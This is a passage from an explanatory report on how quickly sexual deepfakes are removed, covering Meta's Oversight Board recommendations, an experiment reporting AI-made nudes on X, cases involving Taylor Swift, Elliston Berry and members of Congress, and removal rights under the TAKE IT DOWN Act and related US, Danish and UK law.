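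The proposal is a poor fit for the case that prompted it. The Board will consider it implemented when every user can find the option in their account settings, but the woman in this case no longer had an account. It would have helped her only if she had named her friend before leaving and Meta had honored that choice afterwards. Some Board members wanted Meta to consider also accepting reports from any account holder who recognizes a person without an account. That would have covered her, but it is also the version most open to false claims.

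The third recommendation is to add AI-generated sexualized impersonation as a separate category in the ordinary reporting and appeal forms worldwide. In both cases where Meta left the post up, users had reported it as "pornography", a category that does not alert reviewers to possible impersonation. Even the RATI Foundation, an Indian organization that helps victims get AI-made sexual images removed from Meta's platforms, told the Board in 2024 that it had never heard of the rule on "derogatory sexualized photoshop". A clearer form would require nothing extra from the person depicted, but it would help only if Meta had people review the reports.

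### The Board's case against face matching

Public commenters on this case proposed opt-in face matching, which the Oversight Board rejected. The Board gave its reasons in one sentence, citing privacy, surveillance, bias and the effect on marginalized communities. It did not discuss how far voluntary enrollment would reduce the problem.

Meta already compares public figures' faces with those in suspected scam ads, so rejecting a version for ordinary users means face matching mainly benefits well-known people.

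However, there are good reasons to be more cautious about intimate images than ads. A woman who opted in could consent only for herself, but the software would have to scan other people's intimate pictures to find hers. A false match could also lead Meta to treat a stranger's consensual photo as abuse of the enrolled woman.

Face matching could have given Meta evidence that the video showed a real woman, without her having to find it. But she would have had to enroll beforehand and let Meta keep a template of her face after she closed her account. Her friend had already recognized her, but that counted for little under Meta's rules.

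### Meta's response

Meta said it would carry out the decision on the woman's video within seven days and would also act on identical copies posted in the same context where technically and operationally possible. Its replies to the three recommendations, updated on September 22, 2026, are all marked "assessing feasibility".

In its reply to the Oversight Board, Meta writes that it does not believe the new signal of non-consent is "operationally feasible" within its NCII policy. It is still considering connected accounts, though its main concern is again verification. It doesn't explain why a choice the user makes in her own settings would be insufficient. One possible reason is that a controlling partner with her password could make the choice for her. Meta will also study whether a separate reporting category would make reports more accurate. It has not committed to a date for any of these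 changes.

Meta responded similarly to the Board's earlier recommendations. According to CBS News, it was implementing one of the four from 2024 and assessing the other three, but was ruling out using the word "non-consensual" in its rule on sexualized photoshop. WITNESS describes Meta's published answers as "documented refusals". That description is fair for the wording of the photoshop rule, but Meta did make one relevant change in October 2025, stating explicitly that its NCII rule covers AI-generated images. The Board called this change necessary but insufficient, because a victim still has to supply a signal of non-consent.

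Meta has also banned posts that promote "nudify" apps, and it can enforce this rule without hearing from a victim. In November 2026, Meta was still using the same list of accepted signals that had not protected the woman in the video.

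## How fast sexual deepfakes come down: an experiment on X and three known cases

The Oversight Board's cases show how Meta judged three posts, but not how long a victim's report usually takes to get a post removed. Platforms publish little about this, and researchers who follow real victims' reports have to handle real abuse. To avoid that, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), a team led from the University of Michigan, used invented victims in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*. They posted 50 AI-made nude images on X, reported half as copyright infringement and half as non-consensual nudity, and timed the response. A conference on computing and social life accepted the study for October 2026.

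### Fifty reports to X

The team generated five pictures of different women, each naked from the waist up with her face visible. Face recognition software and reverse image searches found no real person who resembled any of them. The team then posted all five pictures from each of ten new X accounts, with popular pornography hashtags and no other text. X did not remove any of the 50 posts on its own in the 10 to 19 days before the team reported them.

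Five more accounts, each in the name of one of the invented women, reported the posts. For posts from half of the ten accounts, they used X's form for non-consensual nudity, with a message that the photo showed the woman reporting it and that she did not consent. For posts from the other half, they used the copyright form, with a message that the woman reporting the photo owned it and a link to an original copy.

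| | Copyright reports | Non-consensual nudity reports |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reports | 25 | 25 |
| Images X removed within three weeks | 25 | 0 |
| Time to removal | About 13 to 25 hours, with a mean of 20.3 | None removed |
| Consequences for the five accounts that posted them | Temporary suspension | None |

X's policy banned sexual deepfakes and called for the immediate and permanent suspension of the original posters, but the accounts in the nudity half of the experiment did not even receive a notification.

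The posts averaged only eight views each. If X reviews widely seen posts first, these would have been near the back of the queue. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to what happens when a fake goes viral, but it mimics fairly well a fake that circulates among a few people who know the victim, such as colleagues.

### How much 25 reports can prove

Suppose X removes a share *p* of the images that people report as non-consensual nudity, and decides each report separately. The chance that all 25 reports fail is then

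(1 − p)²⁵

If X normally removed 20% of such images, 25 failures in a row would happen about once in 265 experiments. That chance rises to 5% if the removal rate is about 11%, so with 95% confidence the true rate was below roughly 11%. The same calculation gives a true removal rate above roughly 89% for the copyright reports.

However, X did not decide each report separately. It removed all the reported copies of one woman's picture within minutes of each other, although the researchers had reported each copy separately. Counting five women instead of 25 reports is therefore safer, and it widens the bounds to below 45% for nudity reports and above 55% for copyright reports. The two ranges still don't overlap, so the difference between the routes is unlikely to be due to chance. But five women are too few to rule out a nudity removal rate of 30% or 40%.

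Neither calculation accounts for a problem that affected all the nudity reports at once. The team filed its reports within a short period, so a backlog or a fault in that one queue would also have produced 25 failures. Another possible problem is that X's nudity form asked for an official ID, which an invented woman doesn't have. The paper does not explain how the team dealt with this. If X set the reports aside for lack of a convincing ID, a real woman with a passport might have done better.

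The two kinds of report differed in more than their legal basis. The copyright message was much longer, because a short version had failed in a trial run, and it gave X an original image to compare with the post. The experiment can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of legal pressure. Qiwei Li, the lead author, attributes the result to legal pressure, telling Hindi (2026) in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* that "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." Legal pressure is probably the main reason, since a platform that ignores a valid copyright notice risks liability for the infringement, and no federal law then required X to remove sexual deepfakes.

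The experiment also can't show whether X treats some groups of people better than others. All five women were white, looked between 25 and 35 and had fairly light hair. The researchers chose them that way so that bias by race or gender would not affect the comparison between the two routes. Adding other groups would not have helped much in an experiment of this size. One route removed everything and the other removed nothing, so only the waiting time could vary, and it already varied a lot among five similar women, averaging 13 hours for one picture and 24 for another. Detecting a delay of a few hours for Black women, for example, would require many more personas.

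The results suggest that victims don't need a verified media footprint to get pictures removed quickly through X's copyright form. The five women didn't exist outside the experiment and had no followers or press coverage, yet X removed pictures reported this way within about a day. The experiment included no famous personas, so it can't show whether a film star's nudity report would have been more successful.

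### Who can use copyright

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law, lets copyright owners demand that websites remove copies of their work. Victims of NCII turned to it because they had no better option, but it fits their situation badly. In a separate study of the copyright route, *A Law of One's Own*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that copyright usually belongs to whoever made a recording, who may be the abuser.

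Deepfakes complicate the victim's claim because it rests on the photo someone fed into the software. Whether she has a claim depends on who took that photo.

| Source of the deepfake | Usual copyright owner in the US | What the person shown can do |
|---|---|---|
| A selfie | The person shown | File a notice herself |
| A snapshot by a friend or former partner | Whoever took it | Ask that person to file |
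| A school portrait | The photographer or photo company | Ask the company to file, or to transfer the rights |
| A press photo | The photographer, newspaper or agency | Ask the owner to file |
| No particular photo, because AI made the whole image | Probably nobody | Nothing under copyright |

If a pupil makes a nude deepfake from the chemistry teacher's portrait on the school's website, the teacher would have to persuade the photographer to act, and probably explain to him what the fake shows. Even owning the source photo doesn't guarantee a strong claim. The claim is fairly strong for an undressed selfie, which keeps most of the original picture, but a face pasted onto someone else's body uses much less of it.

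These rules don't in themselves favor famous people. Photographers and agencies own most published photos of an actor, while a private woman's harasser often starts from pictures she took herself and put on Instagram. The actor's advantage is having an agent who can call the photo agency, which has staff who send copyright notices for a living.

The last row of the table raises a problem for the experiment on X. The US Copyright Office requires a human author and does not accept a typed prompt as authorship, so the ownership claims for the five AI-made pictures were doubtful at best. X still removed all 25 copies, apparently after checking only that the notices were complete, not whether their claims were true. A victim willing to claim a photo she doesn't own could try the same, which gives her an option that an honest victim lacks. However, the notice the researchers used included a statement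 under penalty of perjury and an acknowledgment that knowingly false claims can lead to damages.

Filing a copyright notice can also expose the victim. X's form required a full name, street address and email address, and X emailed the complete report to the account that had posted the image. A celebrity's lawyer can give the law firm's address, but a woman who fills in the form herself may be telling her harasser where she lives. Li and colleagues add that a notice can draw attention to the image and prompt people to post it elsewhere.

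The person who posted the image can file a counter-notice, and the platform then normally restores the image within about two weeks unless the complainant goes to court. Many harassers would hesitate to file because a counter-notice requires their name and address. If a harasser does file, the victim needs a lawyer.

A copyright report also doesn't remove other copies of a picture. In a trial on X, the researchers posted the same picture twice and reported one post, and the other stayed up, even when both were on the same account. European data protection law gives victims a better starting point because, according to the Canadian legal clinic CIPPIC, it treats a person's image as her own personal data, no matter who created the picture. The clinic adds that the right is hard to enforce because it has no takedown deadlines.

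### Copyright notices outside X

Most websites take much longer than X's 25 hours. In *A Law of One's Own*, Li and colleagues drew on more than 54,000 copyright reports about intimate images, covering over 85 million web addresses, and tracked how long reported pages stayed available. For noncommercial reports, which exclude those by performers protecting their income, the median page took more than 45 days to disappear from its host site, and only 5.39% disappeared within 48 hours.

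Google was quicker, dropping more than half of the reported pages from its search results within 48 hours. This may be the most useful part of the copyright route for a private individual, because an employer or new partner who searches her name will no longer find the page that way, though anyone who has the link can still open it.

These victims most often reported small sites, where notices are less effective. Many sites are outside the United States, and some ignore complaints. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) describes one deepfake site that appears to honor neither copyright notices nor requests under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The message board 4chan does accept such requests, but its posts disappear within days anyway, probably before a request can have any effect. By then other people may have saved the image.

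### Taylor Swift on X

On Wednesday, January 24, 2024, sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X. Agence France-Presse reported in Jamaica Observer's *Outrage over deepfake porn images of Taylor Swift* (2024) that one image had 47 million views before X removed it after around 17 hours. The Verge, quoted in Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning*, reported more than 45 million views in 17 hours. NBC New York's *AI-generated nude images of Taylor Swift went viral on X* reported over 27 million views in 19 hours, before X suspended the account that posted the image. The outlets may have counted at different times or included different posts, so we can say little more than that the deepfakes drew tens of millions of views in less than a day.

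Some of Swift's fans said their mass reporting got the images removed. They may be right, but the White House and much of the press were soon paying attention too, and nobody outside X can tell which of these mattered. X later briefly blocked searches for her name.

Swift's fame may have got her a faster response than the nudity form gave anyone in the experiment, but 17 hours is close to the 20 hours that X took, on average, to act on routine copyright reports from fictitious women. Her fame was also why millions of people looked. The image got 47 million views in 17 hours, which is more every second than each post in the experiment got in three weeks. Copies kept spreading after X removed the original post.

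### Elliston Berry on Snapchat

Elliston Berry was 14 and lived in Aledo, Texas, when a classmate used AI to turn ordinary photos of her and her friends into nudes in October 2023. The images circulated on Snapchat. Her family says Snapchat left them up for about nine months despite her mother's efforts to get them removed, although some news reports say nearly a year. Snapchat removed them soon after the office of Ted Cruz, a US senator from Texas, contacted the company.

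Berry had no audience and almost no verified media footprint. The images came down, after months of waiting, because her mother reached Senator Cruz, whose calls a technology company would return. Of the three cases, this one shows most clearly how much a contact at the platform matters, and it suggests that victims without one can rely on someone else's. Very few families will get that help from a senator. Berry later campaigned for the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Cruz introduced.

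### Members of Congress on deepfake sites

In late 2024 the American Sunlight Project, a US research group that studies disinformation, searched 11 well-known deepfake sites for the names of everyone in Congress. Its report, *Deepfake Pornography Targeting Members of Congress*, counted 35,239 mentions of 26 members, 25 of them women. Each mention is a search hit, not necessarily a separate image. The researchers acknowledged that common names could inflate the count, according to USA Today's *Women lawmakers 70 times more likely to be victims of deepfake porn* (2024).

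The group then told the members' offices what it had found. Within 48 hours, content depicting 14 of the 26 members was gone. For another nine, the sites had removed all or most of it but still showed traces on landing or search pages, according to The Hill's *Dozens of lawmakers victims of sexually explicit deepfakes* (2024). The coverage doesn't give the outcome for the other three.

The researchers called this "a large disparity of privilege", because a woman without the resources of Congress would be very unlikely to get such a quick response. But they also wrote that the removals "may be coincidental", as quoted in The Markup's *1 in 6 Congresswomen Targeted by AI-Generated Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (2024). They didn't know who, if anyone, had contacted the sites or what was said. One large site could have removed deepfakes of many members at once if it had decided to drop American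 politicians.

The study had no comparison group of private women. The nearest substitute is pages that received an ordinary copyright notice, of which 5.39% disappeared within 48 hours. The figure for members of Congress was 54%. That figure counts people rather than pages, but the gap is wide enough to make the researchers' suspicion plausible. The gap is weaker evidence that the members' requests caused this result.

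### Why the cases don't add up to a rate

These times cover different intervals, so comparing them doesn't show how many months sooner deepfakes of famous people come down.

| Case | Start of the interval | Time until removal |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright reports in the X experiment | The report | 13 to 25 hours |
| Nudity reports in the X experiment | The report | More than three weeks |
| Swift | The post | About 17 to 19 hours |
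| Berry | The images' first circulation | About nine months |
| Members of Congress | The researchers' warning to their offices | Under 48 hours for 14 of 26 |
| Copyright notices to websites in general | The notice | Median of more than 45 days |

The larger problem is that these cases became known because the victims had unusual attention or access. Swift is famous, and a senator intervened for Berry. Suppose one platform promptly helps 990 of every 1,000 girls who report a fake, and another ignores all 1,000. If one ignored girl from each platform reaches a senator, the public will hear the same story about both. Calculating a removal rate requires the number of people who reported a fake and the number who got it removed, and news coverage provides neither.

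The cases can still disprove sweeping claims. Swift's enormous fame did not prevent a fake from reaching tens of millions of people, and Berry, a private individual, got deepfakes of herself removed even though there was no public footage of her.

### Studies since the 48-hour rule

The TAKE IT DOWN Act's 48-hour rule for platforms took effect on May 19, 2026. The experiment on X predates the rule, so the 0% removal rate it found for nudity reports may no longer hold, and nobody appears to have published a repeat. If Li is right that X responds to legal pressure, nudity reports should now lead to removal much more often.

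The newer studies measure things other than removal speed. In *Mapping the Burden*, Harlan, Jo and Crockett (2026) examined the reporting forms and policies of seven services, including X, Snapchat and Instagram. They found that most of the services leave reported images visible during review. They also criticize systems that hide the content only from the person who reported it. A victim could then believe that an image is gone while everyone else can still see it, so a future experiment would have to check from a second account.

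Platforms still differ in who can use their reporting forms. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* listed the reporting routes as the rule took effect and found that Bluesky, for example, required people to log in. A login requirement also stopped the woman in the Instagram case.

*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), one of two European audits that have looked for deepfakes of politicians, searched 200 websites for all 720 members of the European Parliament. It linked 50 of them, 46 women and four men, to deepfake pornography. The total includes people whose names or portraits appeared beside a link to a "nudify" app. Eight members, all women, had manipulated sexual images of them online at the time. The audit didn't record whether any of the eight had asked for removal, so it can't be used to tell how often such requests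 succeed.

The other audit, Shultz's *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (2026), used the seizure of a large deepfake site to see what happens when all of a site's images become unavailable at once. More than a month later, Google searches for members of national parliaments still returned 47 records from that site. Google can drop a page within two days of receiving a copyright notice about it, but these listings remained after the site was gone. A woman named in one of them might still have to find it and ask Google to remove it.

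## Who the law lets demand removal

X left up the 25 images that researchers had reported as non-consensual nudity, and no federal law at the time required it to remove them. Since then, Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) has let people who appear in intimate images demand their removal within 48 hours. For other kinds of deepfake, Americans still depend on older laws, some of which work better for famous people and some for everyone else.

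### What a removal request must contain

The person in the image can file a request herself or authorize someone else to do it, such as a lawyer or a friend. A parent or guardian may be able to file for a minor, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Act. The image must show her face or something else that identifies her, such as a birthmark. She does not have to be well known, and being well known does not count against her. A valid request has four parts:

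1. a physical or electronic signature;
2. enough information for the platform to find the image;
3. a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the image is not consensual, with any relevant information that would help the platform confirm this;
4. contact details.

The Act does not require an ID, a selfie video or ownership of the original photo. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the removal rules, tells businesses that the protection is not limited to account holders and, in its guide for platforms, suggests giving people without accounts an easy way to file. This is a big improvement for people who have closed their accounts, like the woman in the Instagram case. A platform could still make filing harder by treating a bare statement as too little information, since the 48-hour removal deadline starts only when it receives a valid request.

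If the chemistry teacher reports a nude deepfake of herself at noon on Monday, the platform has until noon on Wednesday to remove it and make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". She doesn't have to search for those copies herself, as she would with X's copyright form.

But a cropped or mirrored version is not identical. Orrick points out that nobody yet knows what "reasonable efforts" means, and suggests perceptual hashing, which assigns similar fingerprints to pictures that look alike and so can find altered copies. The FTC also encourages, but does not require, platforms to use hashing to block new uploads of an image they have removed. If a pupil posts the same picture again, the teacher may have to file another request. She also needs to file a separate request with each platform.

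### Which services the Act covers

The Act covers websites and apps that serve the public and mainly host content from users, including messages, videos, images and games. It also covers sites that regularly publish nonconsensual intimate imagery as part of their business, even if they choose the content themselves. Nonprofits have no general exemption.

The Act exempts internet access providers and email. It also exempts services that mostly offer content they have selected, such as news sites or film streaming services, if any comments or chat are incidental. The teacher can therefore ask a public forum to remove the fake if a pupil posts it there, but she has no platform to send a request to if he emails it to the whole class.

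A platform that breaks the removal rules can face a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, which the government collects. The Act gives the teacher no right to sue the platform, but according to National Law Review, she can complain to the FTC.

People who publish the images face criminal charges instead. Publishing a sexual deepfake can bring up to two years in prison if it shows an adult and up to three if it shows a minor. These criminal provisions took effect in May 2025, a year before the removal rules.

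The removal rules may not cover deepfakes. The Act's criminal provisions treat authentic "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries" separately, but its removal provisions mention only intimate visual depictions. A court could therefore conclude that Congress left deepfakes out of the removal provisions, as the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains. However, the Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, which supports reading the removal provisions to include deepfakes. The FTC reads them that way and tells platforms to remove fakes as well as real images.

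### Three fakes of the same teacher

Imagine that three deepfakes of the teacher appear on the same platform in one week. One shows her nude. Another shows her fully dressed, drunk and sobbing in front of her class. In the third, she recommends a fraudulent cryptocurrency to parents at her school.

The Act covers only the nude. The teacher might lose her job over the drunk video, and her neighbors might lose their savings to the advertisement, but neither is intimate in the legal sense. The Act takes its narrow definition from a 2022 federal law, which requires sexual conduct, certain bodily fluids, or uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or adult female nipple. Showing someone in underwear is not enough. The Instagram video of the woman in the tight dress would probably have fallen outside the Act, as would a realistic fake of the teacher in a bikini.

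For a private individual, the Act's main limit is the kind of image it covers. A film star would have the same trouble with these three fakes, although she would have more ways to challenge the advertisement.

### Enforcement since May 2026

Shortly before the removal rules took effect, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson reminded 15 companies, including Meta, X, Snapchat and Discord, of their duties. On May 19, the FTC (2026) opened TakeItDown.ftc.gov, where people can complain about a platform that ignored a valid removal request or has no process for making one. The next day, the FTC warned 12 companies offering "nudify" tools that they appeared to be breaking the law.

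Those warnings were about the lack of a removal process on the companies' sites. The Act regulates publication, so it does not stop a tool from turning someone's photo into a nude image that only the user receives. Minnesota's nudification ban was meant to fill that gap.

In September, the FTC was still explaining how to use the complaint site, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). It also scheduled a December session for librarians, whom people often ask for help, called *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026). By early December, the agency appears not to have announced a lawsuit or fine against any platform under the Act, or to have published the number of complaints. Platforms may be following the rules, or the agency may not have caught violations. Complaint figures would help show which is true, especially if they included how often people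 without accounts got a response.

Ferguson has said the FTC will need specialized prosecutors and investigators, and that reviewing such material takes a psychological toll on staff. He also expects trouble with offenders abroad, who are already taking criminal risks and are unlikely to respond to a civil agency, CyberScoop reported.

Prosecutors have made more visible progress. In April 2026, James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, became the first person convicted under the Act. The U.S. Department of Justice said he had more than 100 AI models on his phone and had harassed his victims, including former partners, through calls, texts and posts. 404 Media reported in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that he later received 15 years in prison. Publishing a deepfake of an adult carries at most two years, so most of that sentence must come from his other crimes, which included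 cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse.

In May, prosecutors in Brooklyn charged two men with posting thousands of sexual deepfakes. The victims included celebrities, elected officials and acquaintances of the defendants, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*. One man's alleged targets included women who were not public figures and had recently finished high school, Fortune (2026) reported.

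The first website seizure under the Act, in June, involved deepfakes of famous women. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* describes two domains with hundreds of thousands of deepfake images and videos of politicians, royalty, athletes, journalists and entertainers. Italian police had alerted U.S. authorities, and French police arrested a suspect in Nice.

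Celebrity cases may be easier to start because investigators can recognize the women on such a site without waiting for a complaint. The Strahler and Brooklyn cases show that prosecutors also take cases with private victims. Three criminal cases are too few to show whom prosecutors favor.

### Could the Act remove lawful posts?

Jess Miers, a law professor, accepts that nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) does serious harm but calls the Take It Down Act "a weapon of mass censorship". *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (Miers, 2025) argues that the law creates a sweeping system for removing speech. Masnick, a technology writer, condemns nudification tools but makes a similar objection to Minnesota's ban on them.

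The worry about wrongful removals rests on the incentives. Suppose a platform thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that leaving a reported image up will lead to a penalty. The expected cost is

0.001 × $53,088 ≈ $53

which is far more than most posts earn. If the platform removes the image in good faith because the facts make its unlawful publication apparent, the Act protects it from liability, even if the image turns out to be lawful. Checking the request properly also costs staff time. A platform that thinks only about money would remove nearly everything people report.

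To prove the crimes involving images of adults, prosecutors must show that the image is not a matter of public concern and that the person did not voluntarily expose what it shows in a public or commercial setting. A removal request doesn't have to meet either condition. A photo of naked prisoners at the scene of a war crime could therefore lead to a valid request if one of them was identifiable and had not agreed to its publication. If a newspaper published the photo, its own website would probably be exempt, but its Facebook post would not.

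Unlike US copyright law, the Act does not let the person who posted the image file a counter-notice. It also has no specific penalty for false requests. An adult performer whose ex falsely claims to appear in her video would have to rely on whatever appeal the platform offers.

But copying the copyright procedure for nude deepfakes would let a harasser put the picture back unless the teacher could pay a lawyer to go to court. A quick appeal to a human reviewer, with the image hidden in the meantime, might be a better compromise. The Act doesn't prevent platforms from offering this, and Orrick advises them to tell both the requester and the poster what they decided. I think Congress should also have made knowingly false requests punishable, since that would do little to deter honest victims.

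People with power could exploit the same incentives. In a speech to Congress in March 2025, President Trump said he would use the bill for himself, because nobody got treated worse online. The Act gives him less than that remark implies. That February, screens at a federal housing department building showed an AI video of Trump kissing Elon Musk's feet. A request to remove it would have been invalid under the Act because both men were dressed. But a platform under pressure from a deadline and a president might remove it anyway, and the Act would give the person who posted it no right to have the removal reviewed.

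Critics also fear selective enforcement, because the FTC can choose which platforms to pursue. The agency has been less independent of Trump since he dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. So far, it has sent reminder letters to companies with very different political ties, including X. But the letters impose no penalty, and there are no known penalties that could show whether the FTC favors some companies over others.

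Courts may settle some of these questions. According to the Congressional Research Service, the highest courts of six states have upheld criminal laws against NCII, most of them under the strictest test for laws that restrict speech. Those laws had no removal process like the federal one, so the rulings support the Act's criminal provisions more than its 48-hour rule. A platform could also argue that it is still protected from FTC penalties by Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from many claims over what users post, because the Act does not specify how the two laws interact.

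### The right of publicity

The teacher's cryptocurrency advertisement falls under a different body of law, the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity, such as their name, face or voice. A federal appeals court named the right in 1953, in a dispute between two chewing gum companies over photographs of baseball players. State law now governs it, and states disagree about who has it.

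Pennsylvania's statute protects people whose name or likeness has commercial value, and Ohio's has a similar condition. An actor can prove commercial value with past contracts, but a teacher who has never been paid to endorse anything would find it harder to prove. California lets any living person sue over the knowing use of their likeness in advertising, and New York has protected both famous and private people from unauthorized use of their names and pictures in advertising since 1903. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 extends protection to everyone's voice, including against AI imitations.

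Courts have sometimes found that an ordinary person's name and picture have commercial value. Facebook once used its members' names and profile pictures in advertisements shown to their friends. In 2011, a federal judge in California allowed the members' lawsuit to continue, reasoning that a friend's recommendation is valuable to an advertiser even if nobody else knows the friend. Facebook later settled, and members who filed claims received about $15 each. The judge's reasoning would also fit the teacher's case, because the scammer chose her face for its effect on parents who trust her.

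Holding a platform responsible is harder. Karen Hepp, a television news anchor in Philadelphia, learned that a dating advertisement on Facebook used a photo of her from a shop's security camera. In 2021, a federal appeals court let her Pennsylvania claim against Facebook proceed because Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property. The appeals court for California and other western states reads that exception as covering only federal intellectual property, so a victim there may be unable to use the more generous state law against the platform.

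The right of publicity would rarely help with the drunk video or with a nude deepfake that somebody posts out of spite, since neither is used to sell anything.

### The NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act would create a federal right covering all three fakes. The version introduced in April 2025 would give every individual control over the use of their voice or visual likeness in a "digital replica", a highly realistic computer-generated representation that people can readily identify as them. The right would not depend on whether the person's voice or likeness has commercial value. The bill would apply to people who publish unauthorized replicas and to tools designed mainly to make them. Heirs could keep the right for at least 10 years after a death, and for up to 70 if they continued to use it.

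A platform that received a valid notice would have to remove the replica as soon as technically and practically feasible. It would also have to use a digital fingerprint to find other copies, including later uploads. That goes further than the TAKE IT DOWN Act, under which the teacher may need a new request for each upload. The fingerprint could not distinguish someone who reposts the drunk video to humiliate her from a journalist who shows it in a report about school bullying, so a filter might block both.

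The bill exempts news reports, documentaries, commentary, satire and parody, though it limits these exemptions for sexually explicit replicas. It also makes people liable for sending notices they know are false. Its terms reflect the interests of the entertainment business, which campaigned for it. For example, a record company with an exclusive contract could sue on a singer's behalf. But the teacher would have the same general right as Bryan Cranston.

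No one can demand removal under the bill until it becomes law. If both chambers don't pass it before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### Denmark's proposal and the UK's 48-hour rule

In mid-2025, the Danish government proposed amending copyright law to give everyone control over realistic digital imitations of their appearance and voice. The right would belong to the person imitated, not to a photographer. People could demand the removal of imitations published without their consent and claim compensation. The protection would last until 50 years after death. Performers would get additional protection against imitations of their performances.

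Under the proposal, the teacher could object to all three fakes without showing that they were sexual, commercial or defamatory. Parody, satire and social criticism would generally remain lawful. EU law already requires large platforms to deal with reports of illegal content, so the proposal would mainly widen what counts as illegal. It would not require platforms to remove a fake for viewers in other countries.

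The government planned for the law to take effect on March 31, 2026, but parliament may not have passed it or may have changed the draft's terms. Anyone who wants to rely on it would need to check the current Danish Copyright Act.

The UK has concentrated on intimate images. In February 2026, the government announced that platforms would have to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a report or face fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. It intended that victims would have to report an image only once. Like the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the requirement would not cover the teacher's drunk video or the advertisement.

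English law has no general right in one's own image. Celebrities have instead used "passing off", a claim originally meant for traders whose rivals misled customers. Rihanna won such a case against the clothing chain Topshop over a T-shirt with her photo on it, partly because she had a business reputation in fashion. The courts found that buyers were likely to think she had approved the shirt. The teacher has no comparable trade to protect. The "personality rights" that Judi Dench and other actors requested in November 2026 could therefore matter more to private individuals than to the actors, but only if the government grants them to everyone.

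This is how the main laws would apply to the three fakes:

| Law | Nude deepfake | Drunk video | Cryptocurrency advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Yes | No | No |
| Right of publicity in US states | Only if someone uses it commercially | Rarely | Yes, but some states require commercial value |
| NO FAKES Act, 2025 bill | Yes | Yes, unless an exception such as satire applies | Yes |
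| Denmark's 2025 proposal | Yes | Yes, unless an exception such as satire applies | Yes |
| UK 48-hour rule | Yes | No | No |
| US defamation law | Possibly, if viewers could believe it | Yes, if viewers could believe it | Possibly, if it damages her reputation |

### Where private people have the stronger case

Defamation law allows people to sue over false statements of fact that damage their reputation, and a realistic fake video can amount to such a statement. Under American law, a teacher usually has less to prove than a senator. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964, public officials have had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court later extended this requirement to other public figures. In most states, a private individual only has to prove negligence, meaning that the publisher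 failed to take reasonable care.

The difference matters more against people who share a deepfake than against the person who made it, who almost always knows that the event never happened. If a local news page posts the drunk video without checking it, the teacher may win by showing that a careful editor would have called the school. A senator would have to prove that the editor knew the video was fake or had serious doubts about it.

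Someone can lose part of this advantage without becoming famous. Courts treat people who take a prominent role in a public controversy as public figures for that subject. If the teacher led a campaign against her town's school closures, she might have to prove actual malice over a fake speech about the closures, but not over a fake video of her drunk at home. She would face this added burden without a celebrity's manager or contact at Meta.

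Powerful people also tend to have a harder time removing parody and speech on matters of public concern. In 1988, the Supreme Court ruled against the preacher Jerry Falwell, who had sued *Hustler* magazine over a mock advertisement about his having sex with his mother. No reasonable reader would have taken it as fact, and the court did not want juries to punish satire of public figures for being offensive. The teacher is not a subject of national debate, so someone who mocks her has a weaker claim that the public needs to see the video. The humor may still protect that person if the video is too absurd for anyone to believe.

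A defamation claim is a slow way to get a video removed. Section 230 generally protects the platform, so the person depicted would have to sue whoever posted the video and then hope the platform acted on the judgment.

### The cost of using a right

A request under the TAKE IT DOWN Act is free and takes a few minutes. Most of the other rights require a lawsuit, as does the civil claim that Congress created in 2022 for victims of nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII). The 2022 law allows $150,000 in damages plus legal fees, but the Congressional Research Service considers it unsettled whether the law covers deepfakes.

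The DEFIANCE Act would remove that doubt by letting people sue over sexual deepfakes. In *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026), the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an advocacy group, supports it as an addition to the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The Senate passed it unanimously on January 13, 2026, but House leaders had not scheduled a vote by late November, according to *GOP Trump loyalists stall House bill on AI-generated rape media* (2026) from the activist outlet YAC News. This bill would also lapse on January 3. Its many famous supporters include the media personality Paris Hilton, who told House leaders in November that her team had found sexual deepfakes of 83 of the 156 women in Congress.

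If the teacher sued over the cryptocurrency advertisement in California, the minimum award of $750 would pay for two and a half hours of a lawyer's time, at an assumed $300 an hour. The winner can recover legal fees from the loser, which may persuade a lawyer to take a strong case, but the teacher could owe the other side's fees if she lost. An actor who could claim a lost endorsement fee could justify the expense much more easily.

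She would also need to find the defendant, and the defendant would need to be able to pay. The advertiser may be an anonymous account in another country. If the pupil who made the nude has no money, even a judgment for $150,000 may bring her very little. The state can prosecute at no cost to her, but prosecutors decide which cases to take.

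## Cloned voices in phone calls to families

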